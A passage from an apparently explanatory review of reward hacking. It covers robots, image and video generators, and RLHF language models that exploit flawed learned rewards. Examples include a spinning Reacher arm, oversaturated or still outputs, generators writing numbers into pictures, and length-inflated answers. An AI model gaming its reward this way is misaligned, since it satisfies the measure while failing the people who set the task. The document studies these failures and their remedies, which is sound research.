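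To address this, the researchers ask for a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents attempts. Training then makes the preference depend on how the two attempts differ along that direction. A stricter version also keeps the rest of the reward equal for both attempts. When four tasks were trained together from images, the stricter version was at least 96% accurate after the colour swap. The standard method scored between 53% and 87% in the same setting. This was well above its single-task results, probably because the larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two.

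Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to raise accuracy on picking from measurements to 78%. But these reasons were also computer-generated and always correct, whereas people might give vague reasons or not know their own.

### Accurate reward models that train bad robots

Hwang and colleagues built the correlation into their data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found similar failures in data with no deliberately added correlation. They used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a patient's arm.

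The recordings came from an expert agent that took random actions on some share of its steps, from none to all. A computer compared the recordings using the true reward. For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and then used that model to train an agent for a million steps. The reward models were between 93% and 98% accurate on new comparisons. The table compares the agents trained on these models with agents trained on the true reward.

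| Task | Agent trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Itch Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

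In every task, the learned reward rated the worse agent higher. The agents had therefore optimized their reward successfully, and the reward itself was flawed.

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. Its reward model took 13 numbers as input, but the true reward uses only five: the fingertip's position relative to the target and the torque at each joint. The other eight, which include the joints' angles and speeds, are distractors. In the recordings, faster rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight hardly mattered for the recorded attempts, but the agent could spin far faster than anything in the recordings, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed the rest of the reward.

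The researchers then removed the distractors a few at a time. The agent's performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed and was far better with none left. More data, however, made the agent perform worse on Reacher. Its true return fell from −13 with 780 comparisons to −43 with 52,326, even though the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons rose from 94% to 97%.

Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the problem was how the model used a feature it needed. In most of the recordings the spoon approached from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness, so the robot carried the spoon up to the patient's head and even behind it. In this task, more data raised the success rate from 6% to 60%.

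Itch Scratching was harder still. The true reward depends on a combination of position, force and the previous point of contact, and the model failed to learn it even with error-free labels and no distractors. Adding an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had happened greatly improved performance.

HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, was an exception. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward scored the expert about as high as the agent trained to maximize it, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs.

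### Label errors and missing information

Tien and colleagues also tried less reliable simulated raters. One sometimes chose the worse attempt, mostly when the two were close in quality, and another made random mistakes in 10% of comparisons. A third gave more weight to the end of an attempt, and a fourth skipped pairs of poor attempts. The trained agents' performance dropped sharply, while the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.

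The rater who skipped poor pairs made no mistakes. Leaving out those pairs may do harm because the comparisons then include too little bad behaviour, as McKinney and colleagues suggested for HalfCheetah.

Hiding information from the reward model hurt performance even more. When the reward model in Feeding couldn't see the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could see everything. (The table gives 60% for the same task, so the results evidently depend on details of the set-up.) The information was needed only to judge the task, since an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food.

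### Does leaving the data explain the failures?

Tien and colleagues' explanation matches the proofs of Fluri and colleagues. The reward model is accurate on the recordings, but optimization moves the agent to behaviour that the recordings don't cover and that the model scores too highly. Testing the model on more recordings of the same kind can't detect this problem.

One of their measurements supports the explanation directly. In Feeding, they used a standard distance between reward functions to measure how far two reward models were from the true reward. One model was trained on error-free labels and the other on noisy labels. The noisy model was slightly closer to the true reward over the recordings (0.136 against 0.165), but further away over the behaviour that agents produced in training (0.164 against 0.130).

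They also estimated how far each agent had moved from the recordings. Hiding the food raised this estimate from 4.7 to 45.7. The pattern wasn't entirely regular, since in Reacher with the largest dataset, noisy labels led to a slightly lower estimate than perfect ones.

To discourage the agent from leaving the data, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize unfamiliar behaviour and subtracted a penalty based on its output. This didn't help at any strength they tried, and the agent apparently exploited the classifier as well. They also tried continuing feedback, adding comparisons of ten new attempts in each of 50 rounds, but the agent still performed poorly. Earlier work by Christiano and colleagues and by Ibarz and colleagues had found continuing feedback much more useful, and Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary.

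A test from November 2026 suggests that distance from the data is only part of the explanation. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used a learned reward to plan a simulated robot's actions instead of training an agent on it. The robot starts from a policy copied from demonstrations. At each step, it scores 256 variations on that policy's next 20 actions with the learned reward and takes the first action of their weighted average. A harder search gives more weight to the highest-scoring variations.

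In a drawer-opening task, the copied policy succeeded in all ten runs. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better, and the resulting reward model was 97% accurate on pairs held back from training. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search but never with a hard search. In a recorded episode of the hard search, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

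The researcher could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, the hard search succeeded in six of ten runs, but it still never succeeded when only the other 245 were in true order. A search mostly chooses between similar plans, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hardest. Another reward model for the drawer, trained on 500 computer-generated labels, was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's options had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

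In a window-opening task, however, most of the situations the robot encountered were outside the data even before any search, yet searching harder raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392. Leaving the data is therefore not harmful in itself. The outcome depends on whether the reward model can rank the options the agent is choosing between.

This also suggests collecting labels on the planner's own attempts. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels for such attempts in the drawer task, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. These labels were computer-generated, and a human rater might again struggle with the close pairs.

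### Still water as a sign of success

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) looked for better ways to choose comparisons from a fixed set of recordings. They built six small grid tasks with known distractors. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Still water is a good sign of success in recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, but an agent rewarded for still water can earn that reward by stopping anywhere.

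The agent's own behaviour creates this problem, since the training and test environments are the same. In the other three tasks, the environment changed. During training, the goal was usually in one place, or the key the agent had to fetch was usually yellow, and these patterns no longer held at test time.

The IMPEC method keeps the recordings in a single ranked list. It selects the unranked recording that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most, and a person compares that recording with others already on the list to find its place. Placing 32 recordings takes at most 129 comparisons in a basic version of this procedure, and the finished list supplies labels for all 496 pairs, including those that nobody compared. Some of those extra pairs may separate the goal from the distractor, for example by ranking a successful attempt above one that stopped early.

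With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. In one water task with lava to avoid, it averaged 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard method. The standard method's results there varied widely because it learned the right goal in some runs and the distractor in others. But each average covers only five runs, and Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. The experiments also included little noise, and a wrong answer would put a recording in the wrong place and mislabel many pairs at once.

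### Discriminators that memorize the scene

In adversarial imitation learning, a distractor can ruin the reward even if the agent has no way to exploit it. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using camera images from 100 human demonstrations. A version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200, but its score fell to about 30 when the researchers added a blue and a green block irrelevant to the task.

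The discriminator had memorized where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. The agent's episodes began with the blocks elsewhere, so the discriminator could identify them as the agent's no matter how well the agent lifted. It even classified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's. When the researchers started the agent's training episodes with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations, this cue disappeared and the agent did much better.

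The problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first, the discriminator can identify the agent by its clumsy movements, which gives a useful reward. Once the agent moves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain for the discriminator to use. Changing the colour of the robot's gripper between the demonstrations and training also hurt performance.

Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, before the robot has done anything. Any difference between the expert's and the agent's frames at that point must be irrelevant, so TRAIL trains the discriminator not to distinguish them. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks present. Without random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness, its score fell to about 10.

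Reacher's agent could exploit its distractor, speed, because it could control how fast it moved. The lifting robot couldn't change where the blocks started, so its reward just stopped being informative. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) uses a hypothetical camera operator to illustrate what can happen in imitation learning when the agent does have control. The operator works with a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If the classifier relies on the scenery, the operator may end up filming parts of the scene with no animals in them.

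### Position and appearance in current robot models

According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), even reward models trained on large collections of robot demonstrations tend to overfit to appearance and give wrong scores to scenes that mean the same thing but look different.

Luo and colleagues found something similar in Robometer, the model behind many of the wrong-drawer failures. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. In the stacking task, where the two cubes were nearly the same red, it gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two starting positions, regardless of which cube started there. This explains why training increased wrong-cube stacks only when the wrong cube started in that position.

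*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) edits its training images while keeping the progress label the same. It puts a hand or a board in front of the scene, makes small changes to the background, and adds or removes irrelevant objects. This weakens the link between those features and the score, but only for the kinds of change it includes. For example, the added objects never appear next to the target, so these edits would not teach a model to tell neighbouring drawers apart.

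### Inspecting what a reward has learned

It would be better to find a distractor before training an agent. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They then edited the images to test the conclusions they drew from the maps. They fitted their reward models directly to the true reward, so human error can't explain their findings.

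In one grid world, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, which it then covers. The learned reward appeared to depend only on whether a goal was visible. It was about 1 when the researchers deleted the goal, and about 0 when the agent reached one of two goals. Yet agents trained on this reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored slightly higher than not reaching one. The researchers point out that the reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

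In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. In Breakout, it depended on the ball, because the displayed score updates one step too late to help predict the reward. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this shortcut by blacking out the score. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still scored 540, compared with 712 with the display present. Agents trained on the true reward also scored less without the display, so the noisier predictions may not account for the whole drop.

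Inspecting a learned reward function can reveal what it responds to without showing whether an agent will go wrong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warned that researchers often draw subjective and untestable explanations from saliency maps of game-playing agents, and advised using the maps only to suggest hypotheses. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) bases its explanations on whole alternative trajectories instead of single edited inputs.

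In Reacher, a saliency map showed the reward model's positive weight on speed, but the weight was small and could easily have looked harmless. Tien and colleagues could tell it mattered because they also plotted how widely each input varied while the trained agent was acting, which required training the agent first.

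## Image and video generators trained on learned preference scores

An image generator controls the colour of every pixel, but usually not the size of the picture or the number of steps it takes to make one. It therefore can't raise its score by producing more, and can exploit a learned reward only through the picture's content or appearance.

### Removing noise as a series of actions

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, such a model receives real pictures with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written prompt.

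*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a reinforcement learning episode. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when a reward function scores the finished image. Training makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely.

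Their episodes always had 50 steps and produced pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, so a per-step offset could not favour any picture.

One of the hand-written rewards, the size of the image file after compression, was close to a reward for length. The generator could not enlarge the picture, so it added sharp edges and fine noise, which compress badly, and eventually produced only noise.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

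For another reward, Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe each picture, then scored how well the description matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the requested number. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Researchers call this a typographic attack because the writing misleads the model that reads the picture. The paper shows sample pictures but reports no success rate, so we don't know how common the exploit was.

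Nearly all the generator's pictures for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may find simple cartoons easier to recognize, or that the generator's original training data may mostly show animals doing such things in cartoons. Only the first explanation would mean the reward is flawed.

The source of the bias is clearer for the aesthetic reward, a model fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The highest-rated images in its data were mostly artwork, and the generator trained on this reward switched from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings.

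### Brighter, more saturated pictures

Newer image reward models such as HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward are trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices, and each seems to have its own colour bias. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed areas. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Follow-Your-Preference++* that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, intricate and vivid pictures, and PickScore to pictures with the opposite qualities.

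The evidence is mixed on whether preference models reward detail. Shen and colleagues cite earlier findings that these models score smooth pictures with little detail higher. But *AsyncDiff* (2025) reports that some of them tend to reward added local detail and overlook faint noise.

Training can turn these preferences into obvious defects. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on several reward models. FLUX.1-dev is a flow model, a close relative of diffusion models that also turns noise into a picture step by step. With HPSv2, the score kept rising while the pictures became severely oversaturated, and quality collapsed around training step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures became unnaturally dark. The generator and the algorithm were the same, so the reward model must have determined which defect appeared.

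Oversaturation also occurs outside diffusion and flow models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports it in Janus-Pro trained on HPS. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text.

These findings come largely from looking at sample pictures. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead measured brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. They trained several generators on ImageReward at three strengths and compared the results with real photographs. Stronger training fixed some malformed objects but made the pictures noticeably brighter and whiter.

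A biased reward model can still improve a generator that has the opposite bias. Yuan and colleagues studied two models that fill in missing parts of pictures: BrushNet, whose output is vibrant, and FLUX.1 Fill, whose output is plainer. They used reward models to select the best and worst of several candidates, then trained each generator on these pairs without reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, GPT-4's rating of BrushNet rose from 79.4 to 82.7 with PickScore but only to 79.9 with HPSv2. Its rating of FLUX.1 Fill rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and to 84.2 with PickScore.

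### Scores that rise while people see worse pictures

One way to try to catch such problems is to score the pictures with a second reward model. Shen and colleagues compared learned scores with the judgements of trained annotators, who rated pictures for 500 prompts. All the training methods in the table used HPS, a version of HPSv2, as the reward. The last two columns give the percentage of pictures the annotators rated excellent.

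| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.12 | 5.87 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.22 | 6.02 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.22 | 6.03 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.12 | 6.19 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

DanceGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised all four learned scores, including three it had not trained on, but people found fewer of its pictures excellent. Other reward models are therefore a poor check on image quality here, presumably because they reward some of the same features.

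This also weakens some evidence for remedies. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes smoothing the reward so that tiny changes to a picture cannot raise its score sharply. It reports a correlation of −0.80 between reward sharpness and human preference, but it measured human preference with PickScore, a learned preference score.

Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, scores each picture twice, once with a desirable term such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an undesirable term. The reward is the difference between the scores, so a preference for red that raises both equally cancels out. Direct-Align is their training procedure without this step, so subtracting the scores seems to account for most of the gain. But SRPO also explicitly rewards realism, one of the qualities the annotators rated, so cancelling biases may explain only part of the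 improvement.

### Judging pictures against each other

DanceGRPO is a group-relative method. Such methods generate several pictures for the same prompt and calculate an advantage for each:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the average removes any constant that the reward model adds to every score.

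Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences in score. Suppose four of eight pictures score 0.301 and the other four score 0.299. The average is 0.300 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are 1 and −1. Scores of 0.4 and 0.2 would give the same advantages. Wang and colleagues call this exaggeration an "illusory advantage". Training favors the higher-scoring pictures equally strongly in both cases, but a reward model's biases are most likely to determine the ranking when the scores are nearly equal.

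In the paper's own method, a vision-language model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. On a test of how well pictures followed prompts, the original FLUX.1-dev scored 61.3. It scored 58.8 after training on HPSv2, 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward and 69.5 after training with the pairwise method. The pairwise method also avoided the oversaturated and dark styles.

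Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward and converted its scores into win rates, to separate the effect of using win rates from that of using a different judge. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures but raised the prompt-following score only from 63.6 to 64.3, so most of the gain in prompt-following seems to come from the new judge.

The reason win rates help is less clear than the paper suggests. The method also divides them by their standard deviation, so eight pictures with eight different scores get the same set of advantages however small the gaps are. One difference is how it treats outliers. A picture that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of about 2.6, but the best of eight fully ranked pictures gets only about 1.5. This may make training more stable, because a single extreme picture has less influence. Win rates cannot correct the order, so if UnifiedReward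 prefers the darker of two pictures, the darker one still wins.

### Penalties for drifting and combinations of rewards

A common precaution is to penalize the generator for moving away from the original model. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), removing the penalty reduced image quality when the reward was for correct composition or legible text. When the reward was PickScore, measured quality remained stable but the pictures lost their variety. A well-tuned penalty prevented both problems while allowing similar gains on the composition and text tasks. The paper notes that PickScore probably overlaps with the quality measures, so the stable quality figures are weak evidence of whether people would like the pictures. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained on several rewards at once and found that a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking without lowering any final score.

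Such a penalty slows the drift but does not reverse it. Suppose an oversaturated picture and a natural one start out equally likely, and the oversaturated one scores 1 point higher. Under the rule that Luo and colleagues used for robots, the oversaturated picture becomes 7.4 times as likely as the natural one if the penalty strength β is 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely if β is 2. A stronger penalty also limits genuine improvements.

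Another approach is to combine several reward models in the hope that their biases cancel. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding a score for how well the picture matches the prompt to HPSv2 reduced oversaturation but did not eliminate it. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, but their pictures still looked saturated and unrealistic. Yuan and colleagues' combination came close to the best single reward model on both of their generators, although they later found that it still allowed some reward hacking. Adjusting how the models were combined reduced the hacking further.

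Combining models cannot remove a weakness they all share, just as Brown and colleagues' sampled rewards could not detect the idle Seaquest player. Hong and colleagues tested for such a weakness with 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had visible defects, such as duplicated limbs. HPS scored the intact picture higher in 53% of pairs, and an aesthetic score did so in 42%, which is worse than guessing. ImageReward did best of the existing models, at 68% with ties counted as half.

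They then built a reward to detect such defects, using about 200 example pictures to refine a vision-language model's instructions. It was right 80% of the time. Despite its flaws, HPS alone had raised the realism score on a benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding the new reward to HPS training raised it further to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues repaired the generator before any preference training. They trained a discriminator to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. They then converted its output into a reward with the neutral formula from imitation learning. The discriminator's only input was features from an existing vision network, which made it less able to rely on irrelevant details. A discriminator trained from scratch was 95% accurate but worked worst as a reward. After this first stage, training on ImageReward reached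 higher HPSv2 scores for a similar change in brightness and colour.

Training can also make the reward model itself less sensitive to colour. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes. The researchers randomly changed each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation during training, so these became less reliable clues to which picture people had chosen. They still added a separate penalty for the reward hacking they had observed.

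### Videos that stop moving

Video generators usually produce a fixed number of frames, so they can't gain by making longer videos either, but they can reduce movement. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, trained Wan2.1, a small text-to-video model, on three sets of rewards. VideoAlign is a learned reward with separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. HPSv3 is a successor to HPSv2. In the table, dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos that the VBench benchmark counts as moving, and the overall score combines it with VBench's other measures.

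| Reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 | 76.0 |
| VideoAlign | 2.8 | 71.0 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 replacing visual quality | 5.6 | 80.4 |
| The same, plus a reward for motion | 75.0 | 84.1 |

After training with VideoAlign alone, almost every video was nearly still, even though one of VideoAlign's scores measures motion quality. A still video may score well on that measure because it has no jerky or distorted movement. After training with HPSv3, motion almost vanished, but the overall score did not reflect this and was higher than the original model's.

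The added reward uses optical flow, which tracks how pixels move between frames. It restored the lost motion as measured by VBench, but VBench also uses optical flow to detect motion, so the test is biased in the reward's favour. VBench's motion score, dynamic degree, rose well above the original model's, but the extra motion may not have matched the prompts.

Scoring individual frames can reduce motion too. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) compared applying ImageReward to a video's last frame with applying it to random frames. Using random frames lowered the amount of motion by more than 10 percentage points. The paper attributes this to ImageReward judging single pictures, with no information about how one frame leads to the next.

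How training uses the score also matters. In *CoRe* (2026), the reward model kept learning alongside the generator, but the dynamic degree still fell from 68.1 to 56.9 when the generator had to reach a fixed score of 0.9. The reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and training kept pushing it to score higher. Replacing the fixed target with a relative one kept the dynamic degree at 69.4. Pairing each generated video with a real one for the same prompt added another 12 to 15 points, partly because the generator copied the real video's camera and object movements.

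Choi and colleagues also trained a model that animates a still picture, using three algorithms with the same mixture of rewards, including the one for motion. The original model's dynamic degree, a measure of motion, was 64.6. It fell to 47.6 with one algorithm and 51.2 with another, but rose to 72.4 with their own. Rewarding motion therefore did not guarantee more of it, and the reward alone cannot explain the drop under the other two algorithms.

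## Length bias in language-model reward models, and how it compares

Language models can raise their scores by producing more output, which image generators usually cannot do. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches a limit. If its reward model scores long answers higher, the language model can learn to produce the end marker later.

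The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, much as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

### Summaries that grew to the maximum length

Length bias appeared in one of the first large applications of RLHF, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing summaries of the maximum length. Raters preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Controlling for length reduced this to 65%, so length explained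 about a quarter of the model's lead over 50%.

Stiennon and colleagues' reward model favoured length more than the raters did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the raters preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Other researchers also noticed that RLHF made outputs longer, but largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO, the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length, using models trained on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD pairs chat replies from a model told to write one better reply and one worse reply.

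On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each band. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had little room to grow.

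The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, the answers lengthened less and the figure was 15%.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything but length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The target length, L, was 156 tokens on WebGPT, so an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5, one of 156 scored 1, and one of 234 scored 0.5. As another control, the researchers took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

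The table gives the average length in tokens and the share of comparisons won against the starting model. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models judged the comparisons.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 50% | 203 tokens, 50% | 59 tokens, 50% |
| Trained on the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
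| Trained on length alone, no penalty for departing from the start | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

By this measure, the reward models were hardly better than a formula that used no data about people's choices. Similarly, the hopping robot did fairly well on a constant reward. In both cases, a good score was weak evidence that the system had learned anything from people.

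The parallel is limited, though, because lasting longer is part of the hopping robot's task, whereas the simulated annotators did not judge answers by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did slightly worse than the starting model, while training on length alone produced shorter answers that did better.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model explains this. A model can lengthen its answers by repeating itself, but repetition takes it far from the starting model, so the penalty may push the model to add description instead. On WebGPT and RLCD, answers were longer but won less often without the penalty, which fits this explanation. The hopping robot had no competent starting policy to stay close to.

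The two rewards also accumulate differently. A constant reward adds up until the episode ends, whereas the length formula adds 1/L for each token up to the target and subtracts 1/L for each token beyond it. The researchers chose targets that would lengthen the answers without making them too long, so the reward reflected some human judgement about length.

### Why length matters when each answer gets one score

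In most RLHF systems, the reward model gives the finished answer a single score, which removes the mechanism that made the agent in the corridor dawdle. A constant in that score adds as much to a ten-word answer as to a thousand-word one, so it gives the model no reason to write more or less.

Discounting could make the reward depend on length again. With γ at 0.99, a score of 1 would be worth 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.13 after 200, so a model would earn more by reaching the same good score in fewer tokens. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by setting γ to 1.

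Length can therefore affect the reward only as a feature the model detects in the text. The model can learn to favor length from its training data, since the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that raters find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness.

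Although this skew was modest, the reward models' scores depended strongly on length. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.55 on Stack, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.72 on WebGPT, whose data had the weakest skew.

To explain the length bias, Singhal and colleagues examined how the models learned individual pairs. For most pairs, the predicted difference in reward stayed close to zero throughout training. When a model made a confident prediction, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes came from doing so. Length may have dominated because the models could learn little else.

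They also balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation but left the reward model 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly fell. Results were better on Stack, where the balanced reward model was still 61.9% accurate. The language model trained with it wrote shorter answers than before training, and the simulated annotators preferred these answers to those of a model with standard training 57% of the time.

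### How far current reward models favour length

Reward models still tend to favour longer answers, but the strength of the correlation depends on how researchers measure it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on a public set of comparisons from Skywork, a developer of widely used reward models. The model's scores correlated with length at 0.53 on the RM-Bench test, although the paper describes the training data as having no explicit preference for length. The best debiasing method tested reduced the correlation only to 0.47.

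Figures like these can mix answers to different prompts. A request for a detailed plan may get long, high-scoring answers, while a trivial question gets short ones. The correlation is then little help in predicting which of two answers to the same question would score higher, and training mostly depends on that comparison.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between length and reward, both across and within prompts, in five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. They generated 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The average size of the correlation was 0.32 across prompts and 0.10 within them. For the four newer models, the within-prompt correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. Singhal and colleagues' correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 were also within prompts, so the newer models seem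 much less dependent on length, although the two studies used different prompts and answers from different models.

Even a strong correlation with length doesn't prove that a bias exists, since longer answers may contain more useful content, and a bias can be harmful even when the correlation is weak. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used counterfactual pairs to isolate the effect of length. A language model rewrote an answer to make it wordier, then rewrote the wordy version to make it concise again. Because both versions had been rewritten, a side effect of rewriting is less likely to explain the result.

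The preference models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time and often disagreed with the majority of three human judges. Four of them were reward models trained on the same version of Skywork's data that gave the correlation of 0.53. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges also differed from human preferences, and length was among the features where they differed most.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in either version.

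An older reward model based on the language model DeBERTa could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but it often chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

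One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still had a correlation of 0.27 between reward and length on a broader test. A developer who saw only that figure might have tried to push the model further towards short answers.

Training can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model doubled the average length of answers from the language model Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The paper's method, which rescales the rewards, raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Much of the extra length evidently wasn't needed to do well on that benchmark.

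### Where sums over tokens return

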